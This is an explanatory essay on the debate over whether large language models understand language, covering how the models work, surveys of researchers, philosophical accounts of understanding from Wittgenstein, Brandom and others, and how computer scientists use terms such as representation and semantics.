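# Why philosophers and computer scientists disagree about whether language models understand language

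## What the disagreement is about, and who is on which side

A language model is a neural network trained to predict the next piece of a text. Developers then train most models further to follow instructions and complete tasks. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are well-known examples. These systems translate, write programs and prove theorems, and their users often say that the model understood what they wanted. Since about 2020, linguists, computer scientists, cognitive scientists and philosophers have argued over whether such remarks are literally true. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a book on the technology, describes a field that "remains deeply divided".

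People on opposite sides can agree about everything a model did. The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad once prepared for two lectures by talking them over with GPT-4, a model OpenAI released in 2023. When Harnad asked whether GPT-4 remembered him, it replied, "Yes, Professor Harnad, I remember who you are." He then explained that the lectures would deny that such models understand and would ask how they nonetheless perform so remarkably. Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist whose work on neural networks helped make these models possible, thinks they understand just as people do, according to the interviewer in WNYC Studios' *Geoffrey Hinton*. Hinton was speaking of such networks in general, not of Harnad's conversation, but he and Harnad need not disagree about what GPT-4 did in it, only about whether that kind of performance amounts to understanding.

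*Agentic Large Language Models* contains a subtler case, in which someone describes a colleague and praises only the colleague's punctuality. A human listener infers that there was nothing better to report, and current models can draw the same inference. Even if a model keeps answering correctly, one researcher will say it grasped what the speaker meant, and another will say it picked up a pattern in human writing, which a network can do without grasping anything.

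### How a language model works

A model does not handle words directly. Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words from a fixed list, and the network then computes how probable each token on the list is as the continuation of the text so far. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, write the quantity as

P(tokenᵢ | token₁, token₂, …, tokenᵢ₋₁),

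the probability of the token in position i given all the tokens before it. After "To be or not to", a trained model will probably favour "be". To produce a longer text, the software picks a likely token, adds it to the end and runs the network again on the lengthened text.

The network turns each token into a vector, an ordered list of numbers, and passes the vectors through many layers. Each layer revises them based on the surrounding text. Nearly all current models use the transformer, a design that researchers at Google introduced in 2017. In a transformer, a step called attention carries information from one token's vector to another's, which lets a model connect "it" with "class" in "The student chose the class because it was easy". The numbers the network computes along the way are called activations, and they change with every input. The network's weights, which set how strongly one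 part of it affects another, stay the same from one question to the next.

Training sets the weights, which start out random. An algorithm compares the network's prediction with the token that came next and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this over text and program code that often runs to trillions of words. This stage, called pretraining, produces a base model, which continues text plausibly but does not reliably follow instructions. In posttraining, developers train the base model on sample conversations and then on people's rankings of its answers. They now also train models on tasks such as mathematics and programming, where software can check the result.

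People often argue that a language model cannot understand or reason because it only predicts the next word. Millière and Buckner call this the redescription fallacy. A network's training objective does not fully describe what the network does to meet it, and posttraining adds objectives other than prediction. Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, likewise attribute some of the blanket denials to misconceptions about optimisation. This reply does not establish that any model understands, but it does mean that finding out requires studying the trained network.

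The charge that language models only repeat their training data also fails in its simple form. A model that did so would resemble a machine imagined by the philosopher Ned Block, which holds a conversation by looking up every reply in a giant table of possible exchanges. Language models do reproduce some passages word for word, but Millière and Buckner cite evidence that they also produce text absent from their training data and that their capacity to memorise is limited. Millière and Buckner take more seriously the sceptical position that models succeed on cases close enough to their training examples and become unreliable further away.

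### The terms of the dispute

Syntax is the way words combine into sentences, and semantics is what words and sentences mean. The linguist Noam Chomsky's sentence "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" is grammatical but makes no sense, while the same words in reverse order are also ungrammatical. Many researchers who deny that language models understand language accept that the models have learned a great deal of syntax, but doubt that they have learned semantics.

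Intentionality is the philosophers' word for being about something, as a belief can be about Paris. It has no special connection with intending. Philosophers distinguish a representation's vehicle, the physical or computational state that does the representing, from its content, which is what that state represents. On a road map, the vehicle is ink on paper, and part of the content may be that a bridge crosses the river at a certain point. If a flood has carried the bridge away, the map misrepresents the river. A map gets its content from the people who make and read maps. For a language model, the vehicles would be activations, and philosophers disagree about whether activations have any content apart from what people read into them.

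Competence is an underlying capacity, and performance is what a system does on a given occasion. Performance is fallible evidence of competence, since a pupil who has seen the answer sheet can score full marks in arithmetic without being able to add, and a good mathematician can slip when tired. Yejin Choi, a computer scientist at Stanford, told Quanta Magazine about a late-2023 paper which showed that the GPT models of the day seemed good at multiplication but became very bad at it with three- or four-digit numbers. We can't tell from the scores alone whether those models had no general procedure for multiplying, or may have had one but couldn't carry it through without writing down the steps.

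### Opinion does not follow profession

The disagreement first became heated within natural language processing (NLP), the field that builds and studies software for handling human language. Quanta Magazine interviewed 19 current and former NLP researchers for an oral history in 2025. They recalled a 2020 paper in which the linguist Emily Bender and the computational linguist Alexander Koller argued that a system trained only on the form of language cannot learn meaning, using the example of an imaginary octopus that imitates human messages. Koller had hoped that a peer-reviewed paper would end the long-running arguments on Twitter. "It did not put an end to it," Bender said. Julian Michael, then a doctoral student in NLP, wrote a rebuttal as long as a paper. When OpenAI released GPT-3 that June, Christopher Potts, a linguist at Stanford, gave it logic questions, expecting to expose a party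 trick, but had to tell his research group that it was much more than that. Ellie Pavlick of Brown University, who works in both computer science and linguistics, calls these years the "understanding wars".

*What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) reports how researchers in natural language processing (NLP) were split on the question. In May and June 2022, some months before ChatGPT appeared, 480 people completed the NLP Community Metasurvey. The published percentages cover the 327 who had co-authored at least two papers at the field's main venues in the preceding three years, about 5% of everyone who met that condition. Of those who took a side, 51% agreed that "Some generative model trained only on text, given enough data and computational resources ...". Respondents were aware of the division, guessing on average that 49% of their colleagues would agree.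 Agreement rose to 67% when the statement allowed the model to learn from images and other data as well.

It is easy to read too much into the 51%. The statement was about some possible model, not any that existed in 2022. Michael and colleagues also deliberately left "understand" undefined and told respondents to use the definition they preferred, so two people with the same view of the models could answer differently. Agreement also differed by region, at 61% among respondents in the United States and 31% among those in Europe.

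*Research Community Perspectives on "Intelligence" and Large Language Models* (Højer, Jakobsen and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey about intelligence, a concept related to understanding. Between November 2024 and January 2025, 303 researchers from NLP, machine learning, neuroscience, cognitive science and other fields took part. More than 80% chose each of three criteria as relevant to intelligence: generalisation (coping with new kinds of data and situations), adaptability and reasoning. The choice of criteria hardly varied with field. About 29% agreed that current systems based on language models are intelligent, including about 45% of cognitive scientists, 27% of people who gave artificial intelligence as their area, and 14% of computational linguists. About 56% of students agreed, while 77% of senior researchers disagreed.

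The same survey listed language understanding as a separate item, again without defining it. Only 36% of respondents included it among the things that current systems lack. Since about 71% denied that the systems are intelligent, at least a third must have denied intelligence without denying language understanding. Højer and colleagues read the 36% as a shift since the even split of 2022. They may be right, but the earlier question was about possible models that learn only from text, and respondents who left the box unticked did not necessarily believe that current systems understand language. Nearly half also left "embodiment" unticked, although a chatbot plainly lacks it.

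The closest figures for philosophers come from the 2020 PhilPapers Survey, which asked about the Chinese room, John Searle's thought experiment in which a person who knows no Chinese produces fitting replies in Chinese by following a rulebook. According to PhilPeople's *Survey Results*, 67% of the 1,031 respondents answered "doesn't understand", 18% answered "understands" and 15% gave other answers. The survey took place two years before ChatGPT and asked about a rulebook rather than a language model. No later poll seems to have asked philosophers whether language models understand.

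Individual researchers do not divide neatly by profession either. Højer and colleagues list Bender and Koller among the prominent opponents of applying "meaning" and "understanding" to language models, along with William Merrill, Yoav Goldberg, Roy Schwartz and Noah Smith, computer scientists who proved limits on learning meaning from text alone. The philosophers Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever, by contrast, hold that models do understand. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, by the philosophers Goldstein and Levinstein, makes the narrower claim that models meet conditions for representation drawn from several philosophical theories. In March 2025, the Computer History Museum in California staged a debate on whether language models really understand, between Bender, a linguist, and Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI, a computer scientist (*The Great Chatbot Debate*, 2025). An audience could easily have taken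 this for a dispute between linguistics and computer science.

Linguists disagree with one another. Richard Futrell and Kyle Mahowald have argued that the success of language models should move linguistics away from the formal structures of generative theory, the tradition Chomsky founded. Jeff Lidz and Katherine Howitt of the University of Maryland reply that the models explain neither the character of human languages nor how children acquire them. *Large language models have learned to use language* (2025), a contribution to the same exchange, defends the claim in its title and reports an experiment in which people rated sentences by GPT-5 about as meaningful as sentences by other people. Much of this exchange is about whether language models are good scientific models of human language, and someone could think they are not but still think they understand English.

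### Where the fields do differ

The professions differ most visibly in their vocabulary. In NLP, "understanding" has long been the name for a family of tasks. GLUE, a widely used set of tests from 2018, stands for General Language Understanding Evaluation, and a researcher who reports progress in "understanding" on such tests may mean only that scores went up. In 1976 the computer scientist Drew McDermott complained about "wishful mnemonics", labels that credit a program with the ability its author hopes it has. Philosophers start from words like "intentionality" and "content", but they don't agree on a theory. When asked in the PhilPapers Survey what makes a mental state about something, 35% of 717 respondents chose the most popular answer, causal links or natural functions, according to PhilPeople.

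The two groups also tend to start with different questions. A computer scientist will usually ask what a new model can do, where it fails and how to improve it, while a philosopher is more likely to ask what would have to be true for the model to understand. *Language Models Model Language* (2025) takes a strong version of the first approach, arguing that linguists who demand "deep structure" or "grounded meaning" from a model are imposing the requirements of their own theories and getting in the way of useful analysis. But there are plenty of exceptions. Keyon Vafa, who tests AI systems at Harvard, is trying to establish both what the models understand and how anyone could know, according to Harvard Gazette's *Does AI understand?* (2025).

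The two sides also tend to rely on different evidence. Millière and Buckner separate facts about a model before training (its design, objective and data) from facts about the trained model, such as its answers and internal workings. Philosophers and linguists who deny understanding have often argued from the first kind, which anyone can assess without running an experiment. Computer scientists rely more on tests, although they also have proofs about what a transformer can compute in principle. But many of them doubt what tests can show. In 2022, only 36% of the NLP researchers who answered a survey by Michael and colleagues accepted that text-only tests could even in principle measure how far a model understands language, and 88% thought the field put too much effort into benchmark scores. In *Deconstructing Geoffrey Hinton's weakest argument*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus draws on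 psychology to argue for caution, because many different mechanisms can produce the same behaviour. A model's errors may therefore resemble a person's but have quite different causes.

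## What "understanding" means in computer science and in philosophy

In computer science, "natural language understanding" techniques turn ordinary language into a structured form that a computer can act on, according to *Agentic Large Language Models*. In intent detection, for example, a program receives "Wake me at seven" and has to produce an instruction such as "set alarm, 07:00". In textual entailment, it receives two sentences and has to determine whether one must be true if the other is, as "An animal is moving" must be true if "A dog is running through the snow" is. Four of the nine tasks in the GLUE benchmark are entailment tasks. In question answering, the program often has to find the answer in a given passage.

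The usage is at least fifty years old. In *Procedural Model of Language Understanding*, Winograd (1973) described a program that discussed toy blocks and moved them with a simple robot arm. Nobody could give a program everything a person brings to a conversation, so Winograd picked "a tiny bit of the world" where the computer could have "a deep kind of knowledge".

In this sense, high scores on language tasks are evidence of understanding and errors are evidence against it. The main complication is that a program can sometimes score well by using a shortcut, such as relying on a word that happens to appear more often in the correct answers.

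### Technical words with everyday meanings

McDermott (1976), in *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*, turned the complaint about wishful mnemonics into a practical test. A programmer who calls a program's main loop UNDERSTAND has assumed what he needs to show. McDermott advised him to call it G0034 instead and see whether he could convince anyone that G0034 carried out some part of understanding. Programs of the time also stored facts as labelled links between concepts, such as an IS-A link from HAPPINESS to STATE-OF-MIND. McDermott spent three pages on the misuse of "is a", according to Dr. Dobb's, a magazine for programmers. He suggested renaming STATE-OF-MIND as G1073, in a passage quoted in *Truly Part of You* on Read the Sequences, which leaves a program that records only that happiness is a G1073.

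Renaming a routine cannot show that a program lacks understanding. A routine that adds numbers still adds them under the name G0034, and a routine that understood would still understand. McDermott argued that the programmer has to supply evidence of understanding other than a suggestive name.

Wishful naming survives in how people describe tests and whole systems, even though nobody wrote a routine called UNDERSTAND into a language model. Melanie Mitchell's *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021) applies McDermott's warning to benchmarks that researchers named after the skills they hoped to measure, including GLUE and a "reading comprehension" test. When programs beat people on these tests, journalists wrote headlines saying that computers were getting better than humans at reading. Mitchell, a computer scientist, also quotes IBM's claim that its Watson program "understands context and nuance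 in seven languages". She argues that even if IBM's scientists mean this only as shorthand, such shorthand misleads the public and can unconsciously shape how experts think about their own systems.

Even careful authors sometimes attribute understanding to very simple programs. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes an early kind of language model that is just a table of counts of which words occur together, used to predict each word from the one or two before it. According to the book, looking at so few words "severely limits the model's understanding" of broader meaning. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) recommends terms that describe only what a system has proved able to do. A writer who took that advice would say that a program picks out answers in a passage, without using the word "comprehension".

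Philip Agre, who did his doctorate in AI at MIT and later became a social scientist, thought the double meaning of such words was part of how the field worked. In 1997 he used "planning" as a main example. Researchers could say that a program planned a shopping trip only after they had defined a plan formally, usually as a data structure that works much like a computer program. But their sense of achievement also depended on the word's everyday meaning, which an invented term would have lacked. Agre did not accuse them of deceiving anyone. He thought the vagueness helped them carry a technique from one subject to another, but also trapped them. They used "plan" for both a narrow type of data structure and any orderly behaviour, so when a critic denied that people run their lives by such data structures, they thought the critic was denying that human behaviour has any order.

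Agre also wrote that when critics objected to researchers' definitions, the researchers invited them to build a working system on a better one. In a book from the same year, he remarked that computer scientists would "rather get it precise and wrong than vague and right" (quoted in Joho the Blog's *Agre on minds and hands*).

"Understanding" fits Agre's description. When a company announces that its model leads in language understanding, it is making a technical claim about scores, but most readers will take the word in its everyday meaning. If a philosopher replies that the model understands nothing, the people who built it may think the philosopher is disputing the scores.

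### Grasping meaning and using words correctly

Philosophers have no single definition of understanding. In one common sense, to understand a sentence is to grasp its meaning, which many philosophers take to include knowing how things would have to be for the sentence to be true. Someone who understands "The ice is too thin to walk on" knows how a lake where this is true differs from one where it is false, and can work out that a child running across the first lake is in danger. Paraphrasing the sentence, translating it and drawing the right conclusions from it are all evidence that someone grasps its meaning. If a speaker made fitting remarks about ice but had no idea what the remarks were about, that would be evidence against understanding.

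*Large Language Models Understanding* (2025) argues that every language model trained on text is in the position of a person trying to learn a language just by listening to the radio. The paper says people cannot learn a language this way, because they must understand the world before they can understand language. This is a claim about how anyone could come to grasp a meaning, and the Chinese room raises much the same question. Defining understanding as a grasp of meaning does not itself rule out learning from text.

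In his later work, Ludwig Wittgenstein doubted that understanding is something that goes on inside a person while they speak. He connected the meaning of a word with its use in activities such as asking, warning and joking, and he connected understanding with the ability to take part in those activities. In one of his examples, a teacher trains a pupil to add two repeatedly. The pupil writes 2, 4, 6, 8 and continues correctly up to 1000, then writes 1004, 1008, 1012 and insists that he is going on in the same way. His answers up to 1000 fit both the teacher's rule and whatever rule he was following, so a run of correct answers never proves that a pupil has understood the rule. A teacher will also want to know whether the pupil can apply it to new cases, notice his own mistakes, accept correction and explain what he is doing.

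If a model can explain a concept but fails to use it, that is strong evidence that it doesn't understand the concept in this sense. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes a 2025 study by Mancoridis and colleagues in which models correctly defined a concept, such as an ABAB rhyme scheme, and then made mistakes in applying it that no person who could define it would make. The researchers call this "Potemkin understanding".

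Wittgenstein's readers disagree about whether ability is enough for understanding. Fenoglio (2026), in *Asymmetric Communication*, reads him as requiring more, because following a rule means belonging to a practice in which other people can evaluate and correct what one does. On this reading, a machine can produce sequences that match the rules of arithmetic without following those rules. Testing a language model's abilities could therefore show that it understands if ability is enough, but on Fenoglio's reading its understanding also depends on its place among other speakers.

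### Understanding why

A person can understand every word of "Faulty wiring caused the fire" and still not understand why the fire started. In *Better Understanding, Understanding Better*, Wei (2026) gives the example of a child who has learned from an adult that faulty wiring caused a fire but cannot explain how bad wiring starts one. The child lacks what philosophers call explanatory understanding, which many of them treat as the central kind of understanding.

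Philosophers describe understanding in different ways. Michael Strevens holds that there is no understanding without explanation. Stephen Grimm emphasises grasping how one thing depends on another, so that a person who understands the fire can say what would have happened if the wiring had been sound. Alison Hills lists abilities, including following someone else's explanation, giving one in one's own words and drawing the right conclusion in a similar case. The child could repeat the adult's sentence but would probably fail if asked about a similar case, such as whether an overloaded extension lead is also dangerous.

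Daniel Wilkenfeld argues that understanding involves compression. A person who understands a subject has a compact representation from which they can recover much of the relevant information, so they don't need to store a long list of separate facts. The laws of motion and gravity, for example, replace an enormous table of planetary positions. Someone who has only memorised the table can't predict the positions of a newly discovered planet.

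Wei, a philosopher and logician, makes the difference between the child and an electrician exact. Write φ for the fact to be explained, t : φ for "t explains φ", and Kᵢ for "person i knows that". To know why φ is to know of some explanation that it explains φ:

∃t Kᵢ(t : φ).

Ordinary understanding requires one more level:

∃t₁ ∃t₂ Kᵢ(t₂ : (t₁ : φ)).

Here t₁ could be the faulty wiring, and t₂ the fact that a loose connection heats up until the material around it catches fire. The child has only t₁, while the electrician also has t₂, which explains why t₁ explains the fire.

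Wei extends the series to higher levels. The child's knowledge counts as level 1, a minimal grasp, and everyday understanding as level 2. A scientist's understanding is at some higher level, and ideal understanding would satisfy every finite level. Wei's logic also grades explanations. A person may know that lightning, arson, a campfire or a power line started a forest fire without knowing which. The logic counts "one of these four" as an explanation but grades it lower than any of the four alone, because it doesn't identify the cause.

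Most people accept that explanatory understanding comes in degrees. We credit a child with understanding why the Earth orbits the Sun if she mentions gravity, and expect more from a student of astrophysics. Keller and Eisenmann think disputes about language models often ignore this. They criticise researchers who see models fail harder versions of logic puzzles and conclude that the models do not think at all. That conclusion follows only if a system must have a capacity either at the human level or not at all. If understanding comes in degrees, such failures are evidence that a model's understanding has limits, but they leave open how much it understands within those limits.

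### A place among people who give reasons

The philosopher Robert Brandom explains language through the practice of giving reasons and asking for them. A woman who tells her neighbours that the ice is too thin to walk on takes on a commitment, and they may ask how she knows. If she drilled a hole and measured the ice, she is entitled to the claim, but if she made it up, they will stop relying on her. Brandom calls keeping track of such commitments and entitlements "scorekeeping". On his account, understanding her claim means knowing what follows from it and being able to judge whether she is entitled to it. A speaker shows this understanding by answering challenges, withdrawing what he cannot defend and holding others to what they have said, and he can take part in the practice only if others can hold him to what he says.

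Fenoglio, who works in a computer science department, builds on Brandom to argue that a language model cannot understand. The argument starts from Wittgenstein's claim that rules and meanings exist only within shared practices. Wittgenstein imagined a diarist who writes "S" whenever a certain private sensation returns. Only the diarist's own impression could settle whether today's sensation is the same one, so there is no difference between using "S" correctly and merely seeming to. Fenoglio concludes that no fact about an isolated system can establish that it follows a rule.

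A defender of language models can accept all of this but deny that a model is isolated. Its training text came from shared practices, and posttraining adjusts the model to people's rankings of its answers. Fenoglio replies that such training captures some of people's assessments without making the model an assessor. But then the argument no longer rests on the diarist example, and it needs a separate reason for thinking that only an assessor can understand.

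Two more premises come from sociology. Niklas Luhmann held that communication is complete only when the receiver interprets what someone has said, and Elena Esposito added that a computer program can therefore contribute to communication without understanding anything. Someone who thinks language models understand language can accept both premises. They explain how people could get something out of a chatbot that understood nothing, but they do not show that any chatbot understands nothing. A friend's letter also becomes communication only when somebody reads it, even though the friend understood what they wrote.

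Fenoglio takes from Brandom the premise that to take part in discourse is to have commitments and entitlements in a community that can assess them. But understanding probably doesn't depend on being recognised by a community in this way. Courts have at times refused to hear the testimony of whole classes of people who understood the language of the court as well as the judges did. Brandom could answer that these people still kept track of one another's commitments and entitlements, and of the judges'. That is a good answer, but it makes understanding depend on the ability to keep track of these, regardless of who recognises it, and researchers can test for that ability.

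Fenoglio's argument about language models rests on three claims about how people deal with them: only people determine whether an answer is correct, only people bear the consequences when someone acts on it, and an answer that no person takes up has no standing. The claim about consequences is the most secure, since nobody can fine or dismiss a model in a way that would matter to it. The claim about correctness is harder to defend. An agent can run a program it has written and revise it if it fails. A model can also point out a gap in a user's argument and cause the user to withdraw it, which looks much like scorekeeping. Fenoglio classes all such output as candidate moves, to which people then give or refuse a status.

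Another objection is that a system with a rich enough internal model of the world would have meanings of its own. Fenoglio discusses a design by the computer scientist Yann LeCun that keeps only the details of its surroundings that matter for its task, much as a person does. Fenoglio answers that the designer sets the task, so nothing in the system determines which details it may rightly ignore. This answer relies on Brandom's view that practices of giving reasons explain how anything comes to represent anything. Philosophers who start from representation and use it to explain meaning will not be persuaded.

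Fenoglio argues that no gain in capability could change the verdict, because the criterion concerns a position and "No behavioral evidence can satisfy a positional criterion". Fenoglio leaves open whether future institutions could give artificial systems such a position. If new institutions were enough, a model could come to understand English overnight without any change in its weights, which would be odd. The criterion seems more likely to capture what it takes to be answerable for one's words. Answerability matters a great deal when a company uses a model to give medical or legal advice, but a speaker could understand their words without being answerable for them.

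### Conscious grasp

Understanding a remark usually feels like something. The philosopher Galen Strawson compared a Frenchman and an Englishman who knows no French, both listening to the same news broadcast in French. They hear the same sounds, but their experiences differ. Some philosophers conclude that understanding, in the full sense, is partly a matter of conscious experience. On this view, one can argue that language models do not understand language because understanding requires consciousness, and consciousness requires something that the models lack.

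Ordinary cases make it difficult to maintain that understanding requires consciousness. We say that a Frenchman in a dreamless sleep understands French, meaning that he could follow a conversation if he woke up. The feeling of understanding is also an unreliable guide, since people often feel that they understand how a zip or a flushing toilet works until someone asks them to explain it. John Searle answered cases like the sleeper by saying that an unconscious mental state is still one that could in principle become conscious. This keeps the connection with consciousness, but a philosopher who identifies understanding with an ability will ask what the possible experience adds. If a woman followed every conversation and explained every remark but reported no feeling of understanding at all, many people would say that she understood, and others would say that something essential was missing.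 It's hard to see what further evidence could settle the disagreement.

There are several proposals for what consciousness requires and language models lack. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) lists a body, learning that continues during use, and a stable internal state of the right kind. It argues that without these, models lack "human-like, experiential understanding", but that they have substantial functional understanding in limited domains, where they can generalise systematically and reason in several steps. Functionalists, who hold that minds depend on how a system is organised rather than what it is made of, can reply that no one has shown a living body to be necessary. Scientists have not agreed on a theory of consciousness from which to derive such a list.

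Developers are also changing what the systems lack. Agents now keep notes between sessions and observe the results of their actions, and some models control robots. *Agentic Large Language Models* cautions that such feedback mostly reaches a model as text and changes its weights only if developers use it for further training. A sceptic can therefore still say that these are poor substitutes for a body and a memory. But an argument based on what models lack can show at most that present models do not understand, and it has to be rechecked whenever developers add something that was missing.

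Asking models whether they have experiences does not help much, because they learned to talk about experience from people's descriptions of it and could produce such talk whether or not they had any. Fenoglio describes a more careful experiment from 2025, in which Jack Lindsey inserted representations of known concepts into a model's activations and checked whether they influenced what the model reported about its own state. Lindsey found a limited form of introspective awareness that was highly unreliable. Even perfect reliability would show only that a model can monitor its own states, which a car with a fuel gauge also does.

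### Three cases

Melanie Mitchell and David Krakauer reviewed the debate in 2023 and suggested that there may be no single answer to whether language models understand. According to *Agentic Large Language Models*, they thought the models force us to distinguish between kinds of understanding. Others have since proposed their own distinctions. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), for example, sorts machine understanding into three tiers by what happens inside the network. Philosophers and computer scientists already use "understanding" in senses that lead to different conclusions about quite simple cases.

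A pocket calculator performs its task, adding any two numbers that fit on its display, although nobody would call that task language understanding. It also does well on compression, since a small circuit replaces a gigantic table of sums. It fails in every other sense. The numerals have meaning only for the person pressing the keys, and the calculator can neither explain a sum nor notice that someone has entered the wrong one. The circuit's output can give any sum but doesn't show why carrying a digit works, so compression can't be sufficient for understanding.

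Suppose a student has learned by heart Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes. The proof takes any finite list of primes, multiplies them together and adds one. The result leaves a remainder of one when divided by any prime on the list, so its prime factors must be missing from the list. The student recites this perfectly, but when a teacher asks what happens if the list contains only 2 and 7, he says that 15 must be prime. It is 3 times 5, and the proof works because 3 and 5 were not on the list. The student knows what the words mean and knows that the theorem is true, much as the child knows about the wiring. He is conscious throughout, but only of reciting the proof, and he cannot use it or see why it works. He does have a place in the practice of giving reasons, since the teacher can ask him to defend his answer and mark him down when he fails. A criterion based only on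 having such a place would count him as understanding the proof and exclude a machine that had discovered it.

Suppose, finally, that a current language model proves a theorem nobody had proved before, and a proof-checking program accepts every step. Unlike the student, who recited from memory, the model cannot have recited the proof from its training text. People still disagree about whether the model grasps what the theorem means, although mathematics is a favourable case for saying it does. A critic may insist that nobody can grasp the word "ice" without some contact with ice, but it is much less clear what contact with prime numbers would be, beyond knowing the definition and what follows from it.

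The accepted proof does not by itself show that the model understands why the theorem is true. A proof-checker confirms that each step follows from earlier ones, and a proof that works through thousands of cases can pass without explaining why the theorem is true. To test the model's understanding, a mathematician would ask it for the proof's main idea, ask where the proof fails if one assumption is removed, and see whether it can apply the idea to a related problem. A model that did all this would have the ability that Wittgenstein and Hills describe, and it would understand, at least to some degree, why the theorem is true. It would still have no standing by Fenoglio's criterion, because the people who publish the proof, not the model, are responsible for it. Neither the proof nor the model's answers would establish whether the model was conscious.

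| Sense of "understanding" | Calculator: addition | Student: the recited proof | Language model: its new theorem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performing a task | Yes | Only if the task is to recite | Yes |
| Grasping meaning | No | In part | Disputed |
| Ability to use and explain | No | No | Yes, if it can also explain and adapt the proof |
| Understanding why | No | No | To some degree, if it can identify the main idea and reuse it |
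| Standing among people who give reasons | No | Yes, though he cannot defend the proof | No, because people answer for its output |
| Conscious grasp | No | No, though he is conscious | Unknown |

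## How computer scientists talk about representation

Many philosophers think that to grasp what "ice" means, a system needs something inside it that stands for ice. They call this a representation. Computer scientists also spend much of their time on things that stand for other things. In much of programming, they often use narrower words for them, such as "pointer" or "encoding", but in machine learning "representation" is one of the most common technical words. Computer scientists less often explain what makes an internal state about one thing rather than another, or what it would take for the state to be wrong.

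### The working vocabulary

Suppose a bus company has software that tracks its buses, answers passengers' questions and predicts delays. Its programmers might use all of the following terms.

| Term | What does the standing | What it stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Encoding | The bits 01000001 | The letter A in a street name |
| Data structure | A record with fields for route, position and number of passengers | One of the buses |
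| Pointer | The address of a place in the computer's memory | Whatever the computer keeps there, such as the record for bus 14 |
| State | The values of all the program's variables at one moment | In part, the situation of the fleet at that moment |
| Model | A simulation of the fleet | How buses, passengers and traffic behave |
| Feature | The number 3 in a column of data | Three millimetres of rain on a certain day |
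| Latent variable | A number that the software estimates and nobody has measured | Perhaps how congested the roads are |
| Embedding | A vector for the word "bridge" | The word "bridge", and perhaps bridges |

In ordinary software, people decide what stands for what, as they do with a road map. A programmer sets aside a field for a bus's position, and the number in that field then represents where the bus is. If the record puts bus 14 at the depot while the bus is stuck on the bridge, the record is wrong. Nobody needs a theory to explain why, because the company meant the field to hold the bus's actual position.

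Some other terms fit less neatly. A pointer stands for a location in the computer's memory, so every pointer in a program can be correct even if all the records are false. A program's state usually includes bookkeeping, such as a count of the records it has checked, which doesn't stand for anything in the street. Analysts may label a latent variable "congestion" because it rises when buses run late, but it could also be tracking bad weather, a shortage of drivers or some unnamed mixture.

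Millière and Buckner use "embedding" to mean the vector that a language model first assigns to a token. Training sets the numbers in the vector, and tokens that people use in similar ways tend to end up with similar vectors. The vector for "bridge" stands for that token in an obvious sense, since the software looks it up by the token. An engineer can work with the vector without asking whether it also stands for actual bridges.

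The word "model" is ambiguous. A bus company's simulation is a model of its buses, much as an architect's model is a model of a house, but a language model is, strictly, a model of text. *The Representational Status of Deep Learning Models* (2023) contrasts two approaches to representation that correspond roughly to this ambiguity. Researchers in AI and neuroscience tend to look at the function of an internal state, while philosophers who study scientific models ask how the whole model relates to its target, for instance by resembling it. Even if a network as a whole is an excellent model of English text, it is still an open question whether any particular activation inside it represents, for example, a bridge.

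### Designation

Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two founders of AI, defined designation, a concept close to representation. Their 1975 Turing Award lecture, *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry*, describes what they called physical symbol systems. Such a system contains symbols, which are physical patterns, and expressions built out of symbols. It also has processes that create, change, copy and destroy expressions. An expression designates an object if, given the expression, the system can "affect the object itself or behave in ways dependent on the object".

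A pointer meets this definition easily, because a program that has the address of a record can change the record or act on what it finds there. The bus company's software can also use the number 14 to send a new route to that bus's driver, or to announce a delay because that bus is late. Newell and Simon thought that this access to an object was the essence of designation. They also said that a system interprets an expression if the expression designates a process and the system can carry out that process, as a computer does when it runs a program from its memory. They hypothesized that a physical symbol system has everything that general intelligence requires, and that anything generally intelligent will turn out to be one. They stressed that this was an empirical claim and could be false.

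Designation is a kind of aboutness, so it supports the idea that computer scientists deal with representation under other names. But defining it in terms of access works best for objects that the software can reach. If the company orders a bus and creates a record for it, but the factory never builds the bus, the software has no object to affect or depend on, although the record still seems to be about something.

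Errors raise a further problem for the definition. Suppose bus 14's transmitter is faulty, and the record puts the bus in the wrong place. The software's behavior depends on the transmitter, as it always did, because the software gets information about the bus only through the transmitter's signals. The definition therefore seems to imply that the record designates the transmitter as well as the bus. One could reply that the record is about the bus because the company designed it to keep track of buses. That is sensible, but it relies on the designers' intentions, which are not part of the definition. When a network develops its own internal states in training, there may be no such intentions.

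### Two meanings of "semantics"

Brian Cantwell Smith, who worked in both computer science and philosophy, pointed out a similar difficulty with the word "semantics". His 1997 essay *One Hundred Billion Lines of C++* distinguishes a program, which is a text, from the process that occurs when a computer runs it, and both from the subject matter the process deals with. Computer scientists who talk about the semantics of a program often mean its relation to the process, while philosophers usually mean a relation to the subject matter.

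For example, the bus company's software might contain the line

passengers = passengers − 1.

In the first sense, the semantics of this line is that the computer takes the number stored under the name "passengers", subtracts one and stores the result. That fully describes what the line does to the machine, without mentioning people getting off a bus. A paint shop could use the same line, with a different variable name, to count its tins. The two lines would have the same semantics in this sense, although one would be about passengers and the other about paint.

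Smith also warned against assuming that a process has the same structure as the program that produces it. A program consists of symbols combined according to a grammar, but the process need not work by manipulating symbols of that kind. Neural networks, for example, run on software written in ordinary programming languages, but nobody would expect to find sentences of those languages among a network's activations.

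A computer scientist who reports that a language model has learned the semantics of some programs may mean that the model can predict what those programs will do when they run. Other researchers can check that claim precisely by running the programs. A philosopher may take the same report as a much larger claim, that the model has connected symbols with the world outside the computer.

### Representation learning

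Machine learning researchers use the word "representation" openly. The neuroscientist Poldrack (2020) notes in *The physics of representation* that deep learning, the training of networks with many layers, is also called representation learning. One of the field's main conferences is the International Conference on Learning Representations. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, quote a 2015 review by Yann LeCun and colleagues that introduced deep-learning methods as "representation-learning methods with multiple levels of representation".

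According to Poldrack, computer scientists traditionally used "representation" for the format in which a machine stores information. For example, a computer represents the number 8 in binary as 1000, and converting it back loses nothing. In representation learning, the word still refers to a format, but the network changes the format to make some task easier and may discard information.

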